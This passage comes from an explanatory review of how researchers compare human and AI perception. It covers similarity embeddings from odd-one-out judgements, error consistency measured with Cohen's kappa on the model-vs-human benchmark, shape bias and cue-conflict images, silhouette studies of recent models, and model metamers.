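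Suppose the adjustment has produced two dimensions that look like "animal" and "transport". The dog is at (1.5, 0), the horse at (1.5, 0.5) and the bus at (0, 2). The dot products are 2.25 for the dog and the horse, 1 for the horse and the bus, and 0 for the dog and the bus. The bus therefore has about a 72% chance of being the odd one out, the dog 21% and the horse 8%. If people chose the bus more often than this, the method might raise the animals' scores on the first dimension.

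Two constraints make the dimensions easier to interpret. The numbers cannot be negative, so one property cannot cancel out another. The method also favours zeros, so each object ends up with only a few properties. It then drops dimensions that apply to hardly any objects. Because the starting numbers are random, Mahner and colleagues repeated the process 32 times and kept the version whose dimensions reappeared most reliably in the others. Finally, people name each dimension by looking at its highest-scoring pictures and describing what they have in common.

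### How human and model dimensions compare

Du and colleagues applied a version of this method to two models that can answer questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received the name and a short description of each object, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged.

The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match an earlier analysis of the human choices, so the numbers are equal by design. Predictions of similarity stopped improving at around 60 dimensions for both models and for people, which is better evidence that the three sets of choices are about equally complex. But individual human choices seem to involve more properties. To reach 95% to 99% of the full predictive performance, the researchers needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object for people, 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

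Humans, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Each model had 66 dimensions, and 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. That is a fairly low threshold, since a correlation of 0.4 means one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

Some models split human dimensions into narrower ones. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, for fruits and vegetables, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. Gemini also combined some human dimensions, so that "animal-related" and "disgusting" overlapped in a single dimension for insects.

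The clearest gap was in appearance. People had dimensions for white, red and black, and for tubular and rounded shapes. GPT-3.5 had none for colour or shape, partly because it was given definitions of the objects, which rarely include the colour of the one in the photograph. Du and colleagues found that its choices became more like people's when the text described the particular image. Gemini had some shape dimensions but none for red or black, even though it saw the photographs, so its results need another explanation. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may not have the same gaps.

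Mahner and colleagues found a different contrast when they compared people with the neural network VGG-16. They generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the network's representations of 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, and recovered 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from the network, classified each one as visual, semantic (about what the object is or does), mixed or unclear. Human dimensions were mostly semantic, while more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks also had a visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned to match images with captions.

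People therefore appear to rely more on semantic properties than an image classifier does, and more on visual properties than a language model does. The two studies are consistent if human choices rely on both kinds of property. Greater reliance on semantic properties can then make VGG-16 more human-like but GPT-3.5 less so.

The names of the dimensions can also be misleading. Several standard checks suggested that VGG-16's dimensions matched their labels. In one, the researchers used an image generator to create pictures that scored as highly as possible on a dimension, and the pictures fitted its label. But when they compared the network's animal dimension with the human one, they found that some animals scored very low on the network's version, while cages and wire mesh scored high. Its "string" dimension also included thin, curvy things that were not string. These differences were not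 apparent from the highest-scoring pictures. Du and colleagues' labels also describe the highest-scoring pictures, so they could be misleading in the same way.

Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most to each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network picked the same object but relied on different dimensions. Given a dog, a cat and a bus, for example, a person might pick the bus as the odd one out because it isn't an animal, while a network might pick it because it is boxy.

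### Which training choices bring models closer to people

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open language models on 128 THINGS concepts. They asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "which item is most similar to x: y or z?" and built a map of the concepts from its answers. They then rotated, resized and shifted each map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and calculated how much of the variation in the human map it explained. RSA gave similar results.

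The strongest predictor of a good fit was instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and suitable responses. Larger models and models trained on more text also did better when the researchers looked at each factor separately. These advantages disappeared when the researchers analysed the factors together, because large models tend to differ from small ones in other ways. The width of some internal layers and the length of text that a model could process at once still mattered.

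In the abstract, Studdiford and colleagues also credit larger attention heads, the components that let a model relate words. But they found no significant effect of attention size in their combined analysis, and models with more attention heads did slightly worse. Training on images as well as text also predicted a worse fit in that analysis, but the study included few such models.

Some of the apparent benefit of instruction tuning may come from the test itself, because a model that has not learned to follow instructions may answer poorly even if it represents the concepts as people do. Linhardt and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring representations directly. Instruction tuning raised agreement with people from 66% to 79% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only from 81% to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, so it can change how a model arranges concepts, but the effect depends on the model family. Model size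 had no consistent effect on agreement in the representations but a large effect on agreement in the answers, so greater size seems mainly to help models express what they already represent.

For vision models, Mehta and Bonner tested how detailed the training labels need to be. Image classifiers usually learn to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection whose categories include many breeds of dog. Mehta and Bonner replaced these with as few as two broad classes. To create the classes, they took another network's representations of the images, found the directions in which the representations varied most, and split the images at the midpoint of each direction, so three splits gave eight classes. They then trained networks from scratch, changing only the labels.

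Networks trained on eight classes matched human similarity judgements better than those trained on 1,000. They did better on 82% of the THINGS objects and, on average, in every broad category, such as animals, food and tools. Networks trained on coarse labels for only 10,000 images also did better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million images. The best eight-class network scored higher than large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv3, but Mehta and Bonner did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

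Because the labels came from an existing network, the new networks could have picked up some of what it had learned. To check this, Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these classes also matched the human judgements better than those trained on the 1,000 categories, though slightly less well than those trained on the classes derived from CLIP. Classes based on raw pixels failed, so the divisions have to be meaningful as well as broad.

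Instruction tuning and coarse labels appear to change representations in a similar way. Studdiford and colleagues observed that instruction tuning moves members of the same category closer together and different categories further apart, and the eight-class networks also separated animals, food and vehicles more clearly. Such changes tend to raise RSA scores on THINGS. In a set with ten equally large categories, about 90% of pairs span two categories, so the broad divisions strongly affect the score. An eight-class network could match people very well on THINGS and still predict poorly which dog breeds people find most alike.

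### Is there a single similarity to measure?

All these methods assume that two objects have some definite degree of similarity. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected in 1972 that any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so calling them similar means little until someone specifies the respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker might compare the bags by shape or colour, but the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

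The word triplets in Linhardt and colleagues' study show how this affects the scoring of models. Most people judged "meow" to be closer in meaning to "cat" than "rat" is, but every model that had not been instruction-tuned chose "rat". A cat and a rat are both animals, while a meow is the sound a cat makes. As with the starfish triplet, the models' choice is wrong only because most people chose differently.

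The psychologist Amos Tversky raised two further problems in 1977. One is that similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. People in his studies judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. A distance cannot represent this, because it is the same in both directions. Tversky proposed counting features instead:

similarity of *a* to *b* = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only *a* has) − β × (features only *b* has)

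If α is larger than β, the distinctive features of the first item count for more than those of the second. Suppose two countries share five features, and the less familiar one has three of its own while the more familiar one has eight. If θ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the similarity of the less familiar country to the more familiar one is 5 − 1.5 − 0.8 = 2.7. In the other direction, it is 5 − 4 − 0.3 = 0.7.

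Tversky also found that similarity judgements depend on context. When he asked people which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, they most often chose Sweden. When he replaced Poland with Norway, they most often chose Hungary. Sweden and Norway now formed an obvious pair, which made a different feature of Austria stand out. A model that represents each country as a fixed point cannot reproduce this reversal, because the distances from Austria to Sweden and to Hungary stay the same whatever the third option is.

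Mahner and colleagues' definition of similarity partly answers the objection about context. Since it averages over many third objects, it describes how people group two things in general rather than in any one setting. But two systems could have the same averages and still respond differently to particular contexts.

Another answer is to let the context change how much each dimension counts. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) reports that Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can match human judgements very well if the dimensions' weights vary with context. Suppose a dog scores 1 for "animal" and 0 for "vehicle", a canoe scores 0 and 1, and a horse-drawn cart scores 1 and 1. With equal weights, the cart is equally similar to the dog and the canoe. If the context doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle",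 the cart's similarity to the dog is 2 and its similarity to the canoe is 0.5, so the canoe becomes the odd one out.

Born and colleagues built a vision model that works in roughly this way. It uses a context image to produce a table of weights for comparing the three images in a triplet. When the context was a deer and the triplet was a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, people's choices made the canoe the odd one out. The context-sensitive model also chose the canoe, while a version that ignored the deer chose the dog. Using the context improved accuracy by up to 15% across six sets of image representations, including three that other researchers had already adjusted to match human judgements.

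Part of this gain comes from how the researchers built the test. In the original experiment, people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned these choices into an odd-one-out task by grouping the two chosen images with one that the person had not chosen, which became the odd one out. The right answer therefore depended on the central image, and a model that ignored it lacked information that people had used. The result shows that a model can learn which features matter in a given context, but it does not show how often context changes people's judgements in everyday life.

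The model also meets Goodman's objection only by incorporating much of it. Its similarities always depend on context, and it had to learn from human choices which features matter in each context. It does not address Tversky's point about direction, because it gives two images the same similarity whichever comes first. Born and colleagues say future models would need to handle asymmetry in tasks where people compare one image with a reference.

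## Comparing which items humans and models get wrong

Similarity judgements have no correct answers, so researchers can only check whether a model makes the same choices as people. In naming the object in a picture, each answer is right or wrong, so researchers can also check whether a model and a person make mistakes on the same pictures.

Suppose a person and a model each name the objects in 100 silhouettes, and both get 80 right. The person might fail mostly on animals seen from the front, whose outlines hide their legs, while the model fails mostly on objects with thin parts, such as bicycles. They are equally accurate but seem to rely on different parts of the outline. The psychologist David Green argued in the 1960s that theories of perception should predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. He expected accuracy to become a poor way to judge such theories as they improved.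 Geirhos and colleagues drew on his idea when they proposed error consistency in 2020.

### Calculating error consistency

Error consistency uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. The researcher marks every response right or wrong, and counts the images on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong. The share of such images is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is the share that two independent judges with the same accuracies would reach by chance. Kappa is then:

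kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the person and the model are both right on 72 of the 100 silhouettes and both wrong on 12, so their observed agreement is 0.84. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the images (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so the expected agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

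A kappa of 1 means the two judges are right and wrong on exactly the same images. A kappa of 0 means their results overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative kappa means they overlap less. In the earlier example of two judges who each named 95 of 100 photographs correctly but missed different ones, the observed agreement is 0.90 and the expected agreement is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05.

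The calculation ignores what the wrong answers were. If a silhouette shows a bear and a person says "dog" while a model says "chair", they count as agreeing because both are wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports misclassification agreement, which is how often two judges give the same answer when both are wrong.

Suppose a better model names all 100 silhouettes correctly. It agrees with the person on the 80 images the person got right, so the observed agreement is 0.80. The expected agreement is also 0.80 (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2), which makes kappa 0. Klein and colleagues prove that this happens whenever exactly one judge is perfect. If both are perfect, kappa is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

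Kappa is 0 here only because the model made no mistakes to compare with the person's, whereas a kappa of 0 would normally suggest that two judges use unrelated strategies. Error consistency is therefore useful only when the images are hard enough for both judges to get some wrong.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

People and models name almost all ordinary photographs correctly, so researchers make the images harder. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) introduced model-vs-human, a widely used benchmark. In its 17 experiments, people and models assign each altered image to one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. Five experiments use sketches, outlines, silhouettes, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The other twelve distort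 photographs, for example by adding noise, blurring them or reducing their contrast, often at several strengths.

Ninety people gave 85,120 responses in a darkened laboratory. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise. The researchers tested a few people on many images each, usually four to six people per experiment, because a laboratory let them control the screen, the timing and the viewing distance. Everyone in an experiment saw the same images, as error consistency requires. To score a model, the researchers calculate kappa between the model and each person at each strength of a distortion. They average these values across people, then across strengths, then across experiments.

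Some of the human data came from earlier studies, and in the first results from them, models' errors matched people's poorly. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2020 that, on images with conflicting shape and texture, people had an average kappa of 0.33 with each other, while ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had a kappa of only 0.07 with people. CORnet-S, which imitates parts of the brain's visual system and led a benchmark of brain similarity at the time, also had a kappa of 0.07 with people. The two networks had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, so the brain-inspired design had hardly changed which images the network got wrong.

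One possible reason is that the networks had learned from the same photographs. Networks trained on the same images may pick up the same shortcuts, features that identify an object in those images but not elsewhere. The 2021 study supports this idea, because two copies of one network trained on different image collections agreed less about which images were hard than two very different networks trained on the same collection.

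The 2021 study tested 52 models. The best matched or exceeded people's accuracy in most of the experiments, but their mistakes still differed from people's. Noisy Student, a classifier trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people overall but had a low error consistency with them. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with text, came closest to people. The researchers could not attribute this to any single feature of CLIP. Neither training another network on labels CLIP had produced nor using CLIP's training method with an older network design improved recognition of distorted images.

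The pattern also varied between experiments. People were more accurate than the models on sketches, outlines, silhouettes, blurred images and images with conflicting shape and texture. In those five experiments, the more accurate a model was, the more its mistakes resembled people's. In the other twelve, models were more accurate than people, and the mistakes of the more accurate models did not resemble people's any more closely.

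### How accuracy and sample size limit the score

Klein and colleagues give kappa a more concrete meaning. Suppose a model copies the person's result on some images, so that it is right exactly when the person is. On the rest, it is right or wrong independently of the person, with the same accuracy. Kappa then equals the share of images on which the model copies.

In the silhouette example, a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to a model that copies the person's answers on half the images and answers the rest independently. Of the 80 silhouettes that the person named correctly, the model gets 40 right by copying and 32 of the other 40 right independently, so both get 72 right. Real models don't copy people's answers, and a kappa of 0.5 could also come from a moderate tendency, across all the images, to get the same ones wrong.

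This interpretation is exact only when the two judges are equally accurate. When their accuracies differ, they must disagree on some images, so kappa cannot reach 1. The table compares models of different accuracy with a person who gets 80 of 100 images right. Each row shows the best case, in which the person also misses every image that the model misses.

| Model's accuracy | Images both get right | Images both get wrong | Highest possible kappa |
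|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 80 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 80 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 80 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The person also makes every mistake that the model with 95% accuracy makes, yet the model scores only 0.35. In the model-vs-human data, models and people often differ widely in accuracy, while two people are usually closer. For that reason alone, people can be expected to score higher with each other than with models, apart from any difference in which images they find hard.

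These limits may also help explain why more accurate models tended to make more human-like mistakes in only five of the 17 experiments. A model's highest possible kappa rises as its accuracy gets closer to that of humans, so greater accuracy raised the limit where people were more accurate than models and lowered it where models were already more accurate than people.

Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right about half the time, because kappa then equals the share of copied results whatever the model's accuracy. This makes the score easier to interpret, but a difference in accuracy still limits how high it can go. If a person is right half the time and a model is right 95% of the time, kappa cannot exceed 0.1.

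Kappa is also noisy, because a few images can change it considerably, and researchers often reported it without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate one by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from the recorded trials, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. The middle 95% of the results gives a range of plausible values. For the 100 silhouettes in the example, the range around 0.5 would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Even with 400 images, the range would be about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between people and models in the benchmark. Klein and colleagues suggest collecting at least 1,000 trials from each judge, with an accuracy of around 75%.

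An average over 17 experiments is more stable than the result of any one of them. When Klein and colleagues resampled the whole benchmark 10,000 times, people remained more consistent with each other than with the models. This gap is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling chance, although differences in accuracy may account for part of it.

Many of the differences between models were less certain. Every model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The correlation between the original ranking and the resampled ones, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.88. Tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. Klein and colleagues give this share as 88%, which does not fit their own definition of tau. The benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones, but not models with similar scores.

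The problem was worse in Brain-Score, a benchmark that reuses some of these data and ranks models by how closely they resemble brains and human behaviour. A version of CLIP came first, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. Brain-Score does not store the responses, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them for this analysis.

Xu and colleagues reanalysed the model-vs-human data according to how hard people found each distortion. In 11 of the 65 distorted conditions, people did not do significantly better than guessing. Error consistency between people was much lower on the hardest images, so a model's low error consistency with people on those images is not evidence that it uses an unusual strategy. On images of easy to moderate difficulty, models trained on both images and text resembled people most consistently, but no model reached the error consistency that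 people had with each other. On mildly distorted images, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement.

### Blurring as a test of a rival explanation

A high kappa doesn't show why a model's mistakes resemble people's. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested three text-to-image models, including Google's Imagen, as image classifiers. To classify a picture with Imagen, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise once for each possible label, and chose the label that gave the best reconstruction. Imagen had a kappa of 0.31 with people on the model-vs-human benchmark, the highest reported at the time.

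Most image classifiers learn only to tell categories apart, but Imagen learns to generate images. Jaini and colleagues suggested that its human-like behaviour might come from this training, or from the noise used in it. If so, the result could be a hint that human vision also works partly by generating expectations of what a person will see.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. Before classifying a picture, Imagen shrinks it from 224 × 224 pixels to 64 × 64, which removes fine detail. Imagen therefore differed from ordinary classifiers in both its training and the sharpness of its input, and its score alone couldn't show which difference mattered.

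To separate the two, Wolff and colleagues tested a model that had not learned to generate images, a version of OpenCLIP (an open counterpart of CLIP). They blurred the test images before the model classified them, but did not retrain it. They then compared its results with those of people who had seen the images without this extra blurring.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 72% |
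| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, no extra blurring | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 72% |

Shrinking the images as Imagen does raised OpenCLIP's kappa above Imagen's, and blurring them directly raised it further. Neither change should have helped if human-like mistakes depended on generative training. Blurring also raised kappa for almost all the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested, usually up to a point, after which more blur lowered it.

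The result shows that a model can reach Imagen's level of error consistency without generative training. It is weaker evidence about what caused Imagen's score, because Wolff and colleagues did not test Imagen on full-resolution images. Generative training could still contribute. The other two generators in Jaini and colleagues' study, Stable Diffusion and Parti, also relied on shape about as much as people do, even though the shrinking step that Wolff and colleagues identify is specific to Imagen's procedure.

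The extra mistakes OpenCLIP made after blurring must have fallen largely on images that people also got wrong. Blurring lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human level, which raised its highest possible kappa. But if the extra mistakes had been random, its kappa would have dropped to about 0.24, according to a rough calculation that treats the benchmark as a single test. When Wolff and colleagues instead kept the fine detail and removed the coarse information, accuracy fell sharply and kappa was low.

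Wolff and colleagues suggest that blurring works because it imitates the early stages of human vision. The eye loses some fine detail, and people are less sensitive to what remains when an image appears only briefly. The blur that gave the highest kappa was close to the blur that best approximates human sensitivity at 200 milliseconds. A filter based directly on measurements of human sensitivity gave a kappa of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best blur. If this explanation is right, people and OpenCLIP differed partly because their later processing started from different images.

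The researchers did not test whether a different filter would suit longer viewing times. People who have more time make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those mistakes comes from lapses of attention, which would make kappa hard to interpret. A computer search for the filter that raised kappa most also produced a form of blur, with a kappa of 0.38. That figure may be slightly too high because the search used the same images as the final test.

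Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest kappa any set of responses could achieve on the benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. This is higher than the 0.43 between people because a model could match the errors people share without adding the idiosyncratic errors each person makes. As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its highest possible kappa approaches 0. The benchmark rewards both accuracy and human-like mistakes, so beyond a certain point a model can improve on one only by doing worse on the other.

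### Newer models and silhouettes

The silhouette test that Athreya and Malladi published in August 2026 includes much newer models, such as versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude. The test is part of a study of Gestalt principles, which describe how people organise what they see into wholes. Silhouettes test closure, the tendency to complete a shape from partial information. Three other tasks test similarity, the tendency to group things that share a property such as colour.

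Of the 45 models, 34 beat human accuracy, but only four of those also matched the average kappa between people (0.489). The table compares these four with two of the other 30. The last column shows how often each model chose the same odd one out as most people on 500 triplets from THINGS.

| Model | Silhouette accuracy | Kappa with people | Agreement on THINGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 40.4% |
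| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 | 45.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 | 41.2% |

Athreya and Malladi argue that a model's accuracy does not constrain its kappa. The limits that Klein and colleagues describe show that it does to some extent, but they cannot explain all the differences in kappa between these models. GPT-5.4-Pro and SigLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, were about equally accurate but had very different kappas. Across all 45 models, the correlation between the accuracy and kappa rankings was only 0.38.

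The scores have wide margins of error because the test used only 80 silhouettes and ten people, and even the range for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human average. GPT-5.4-Pro was above the human average by only 0.004, and the researchers left out six of its 80 responses because they could not read an answer from them. The best of 45 noisy scores are also likely to be somewhat inflated, because some of the top models probably happened to suit these particular images. Chance may also contribute to the large drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7.

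Silhouettes were also a likely place for models to catch up, because in the 2021 benchmark they were among the five kinds of image on which more accurate models already made more human-like mistakes. Athreya and Malladi did not calculate kappa for any of the other distortions, so their result doesn't show whether the newer models have closed the gap on those.

The remaining two tasks were to pick the odd one out of three colours and to count the groups of coloured points in a chart. Even within the study, models that resembled people on one task often did not on another, and the correlations between model rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa on silhouettes, but on THINGS it barely beat the 39% that a model would score by always choosing the picture in the same position. On THINGS, GPT-5.5 agreed with people more often than any of the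 other 44 models did.

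## Test items designed to separate humans from models

In ordinary photographs of animals, shape and texture indicate the same animal, so a judge that relies on outlines and one that relies on fur might give the same answer on 98 of 100 pictures. Adding noise makes the animals harder to identify but doesn't separate the two strategies, because the outline and any remaining fur still belong to the same animal.

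Researchers design diagnostic items, on which different strategies lead to different answers. Shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, a judge that goes by outline will call it a cat, and one that goes by texture will call it an elephant. The two might agree on 98% of ordinary pictures but would agree on almost none like this. Bowers (2022) recommends experiments that vary one feature at a time, because when features occur together in natural images, a model can use either one to reach the right answer.

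A good diagnostic item also has to isolate the difference it is meant to test. If giving a pictured cat elephant skin made its outline harder for a network to detect, the answer "elephant" would not show that the network relies more on texture than on shape. Much of the disagreement about these tests is over whether their items meet this condition.

### Cue-conflict images and shape bias

Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Robert Geirhos and others introduced them in 2019, using style transfer, in which a neural network repaints one picture with the surface patterns of a second. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat in elephant skin, a bear made of aluminium cans and an airplane filled with clock faces. People named the shape almost every time. Four image classifiers tended to go by texture, labelling the three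 images elephant, can and clock.

The standard score from this test is shape bias. Wolff and colleagues describe how researchers calculate it from the 1,200 cue-conflict images in the model-vs-human benchmark. The researchers discard every image on which the model's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture, and work out what share of the remaining answers follow the shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

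People score 0.96, while ResNet-50 scored about 0.22 in the 2019 study. A model guessing at random would score about 0.5, because it would choose the shape and the texture equally often.

Discarding the other answers makes the score easy to misread. Wolff and colleagues point out that a model can get a high shape bias by naming the shape in a few images and giving nonsensical answers for the rest. The table shows three invented models.

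| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | Shapes named, out of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 960 | 120 | 120 | 0.89 | 80% |
| B | 320 | 40 | 840 | 0.89 | 27% |
| C | 12 | 0 | 1,188 | 1.00 | 1% |

Models A and B have the same shape bias, although A recognises three times as many shapes as B. Model C has a higher shape bias than people do, even though it recognises only 12 shapes in 1,200 images.

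The score also measures shape only relative to texture, so a model that lost its ability to recognise textures would appear to have become better at recognising shapes. For example, blurring the images more kept raising OpenCLIP's shape bias even after the model's mistakes had started to become less like people's.

Later models score much higher than the early classifiers. OpenCLIP scores 0.60 without blurring, and Imagen scores 0.99, though shrinking its input probably accounts for some of that. In models that answer questions about pictures, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) raised shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the prompt, as reported in *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* None of their models reached the human level.

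Those models are now old. In Athreya and Malladi's test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 named silhouettes more accurately than people did, so they can evidently use outlines. But a silhouette has no competing texture, so the result can't show whether these models would follow outline or texture when the two conflict.

### Texture, local shape and whole shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the usual reading of the early result. Most of the early studies used CNNs, or convolutional neural networks. The researchers suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, instead of setting two cues against each other, and measured how much worse people and networks became at recognising the objects. Turning a photograph grey, for instance, should make recognition harder for a person or network that relies on colour. The CNNs turned out to depend mainly on local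 shape, such as the outline of an ear or a paw, rather than texture. Models trained on images and text came closest to people.

If that is right, the CNNs still differ from people, but in a different way. People see how a cat's ears, back and paws fit together, while a network could recognise each part without using their arrangement.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, altered animal silhouettes to disrupt the overall shape while keeping local pieces of the outline. In one version, they flipped the top half of the animal from left to right and rejoined it to the bottom half. People recognised fewer of these animals than of the intact ones. The deep learning models did about as well on both, which suggests that they had not been using the whole shape.

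Visual anagrams test the same ability without making the picture look broken. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses an image generator to produce 16 square patches that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A classifier that ignores the arrangement must give both pictures the same label, so it can be right about only one. Models get credit for a pair only if they name both animals. Since the two pictures contain the same textures, a model that scores well must have used the arrangement, whatever its shape bias.

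The 86 models in the study varied widely. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, was among the best, as were SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, which learned from images and text. Some current models therefore use the arrangement of parts. A model with a high shape bias may not, because it can follow shape in a cue-conflict image by recognising one distinctive piece of the outline.

### The 2026 silhouette study

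In a much larger comparison, published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and others at New York University compared people with more than 200 neural networks of varied design and training. According to a report by the German news agency dpa, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, which keep only the outline. Others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. The researchers also filled whole pictures with rows of small objects, which kept the internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

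No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all these conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever the overall outline was the only clue. In ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026), He concludes that current computer vision models are not entirely human-like, even though they learned from a huge number of photographs taken by people.

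Deutschlandfunk (2026) also describes a follow-up experiment in which the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. The crosses serve the same purpose as the elephant skin in a cue-conflict image. People still easily named the cat or the butterfly, but most of the networks gave wrong answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail".

All three of those answers are among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the networks that produced them were probably limited to that list, like the network in Zhou and Firestone's study, and could not have produced "a cat made of crosses". Chain mail is also a reasonable description of a field of small crosses if the question is about the surface. The answer is wrong because people took the question to be about the outlined object, but a network that has only ever produced one label per picture has no instruction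 specifying whether to label the object or the surface.

The study's conclusion applies to networks trained on images and text as well as to ordinary image classifiers. The networks trained on images and text were more human-like overall, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or made it the only clue. It is less clear whether the conclusion extends to chat models such as GPT-5.5. That model outscored people in Athreya and Malladi's test, but the people saw each silhouette only briefly, and the two studies used different pictures and models. Any of these differences could explain why their results disagree.

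A network that fails on silhouettes might be unable to represent whole shapes, or it might represent them but give them little weight. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, discusses both explanations. The researchers replaced the surfaces of objects with other textures. People identified 87% of the objects by shape, while five networks averaged 35%. The exact size of this gap means little because people and networks did somewhat different tasks.

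Training a network on pictures in which texture gives no clue to the answer can help choose between the explanations. In earlier studies, networks trained this way classified objects by shape. This suggests that at least part of the gap comes from what ordinary training rewards, since texture is usually enough to identify an object in a photograph. But the retrained networks may not use shape as people do, because they could have learned to recognise more pieces of outline.

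### Metamers

Metamers can reveal differences nobody has thought of, while cue-conflict images and silhouettes test a difference that researchers already suspect. The word "metamer" comes from the study of colour, where it refers to physically different lights that look the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

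A network has metamers because its layers discard information. If a layer added the brightness of two pixels, the inputs (3, 1) and (0, 4) would both produce 4, and no later layer could distinguish them. Some of this loss is useful, since a network that recognises cats should ignore where the cat is in the picture and how bright the room is. The test is whether the network ignores the same things people do.

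The researchers take a natural image, such as one of a cat, and record the network's response at one layer as a list of numbers. They then give the network an image of random noise and measure the distance between the two responses, for example by adding up the squared differences between their numbers. They use the network's weights to calculate how a small change to each pixel of the noise image would affect this distance. They change every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeat the process thousands of times.

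The result is a new image that produces nearly the same response in the network as the cat image. The researchers keep it only if the two responses match much more closely than the responses to unrelated images do and the network still labels it a cat. They then show it to people, who choose from 16 categories.

A metamer is an image generated to produce nearly the same response in one layer of a network as a photograph does, such as a photograph of a cat. If people ignored everything that the network ignores, they would see a cat in the metamer too. People usually recognised metamers made from a network's early layers. But metamers from late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people, though the network classified these images as it did the original photographs.

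The researchers repeated the test with speech. The networks had learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording, and people reported the word they heard in the altered recordings. Late-layer metamers were again often unrecognisable to people. A preference for texture over shape cannot explain this failure, because it also occurs with sound.

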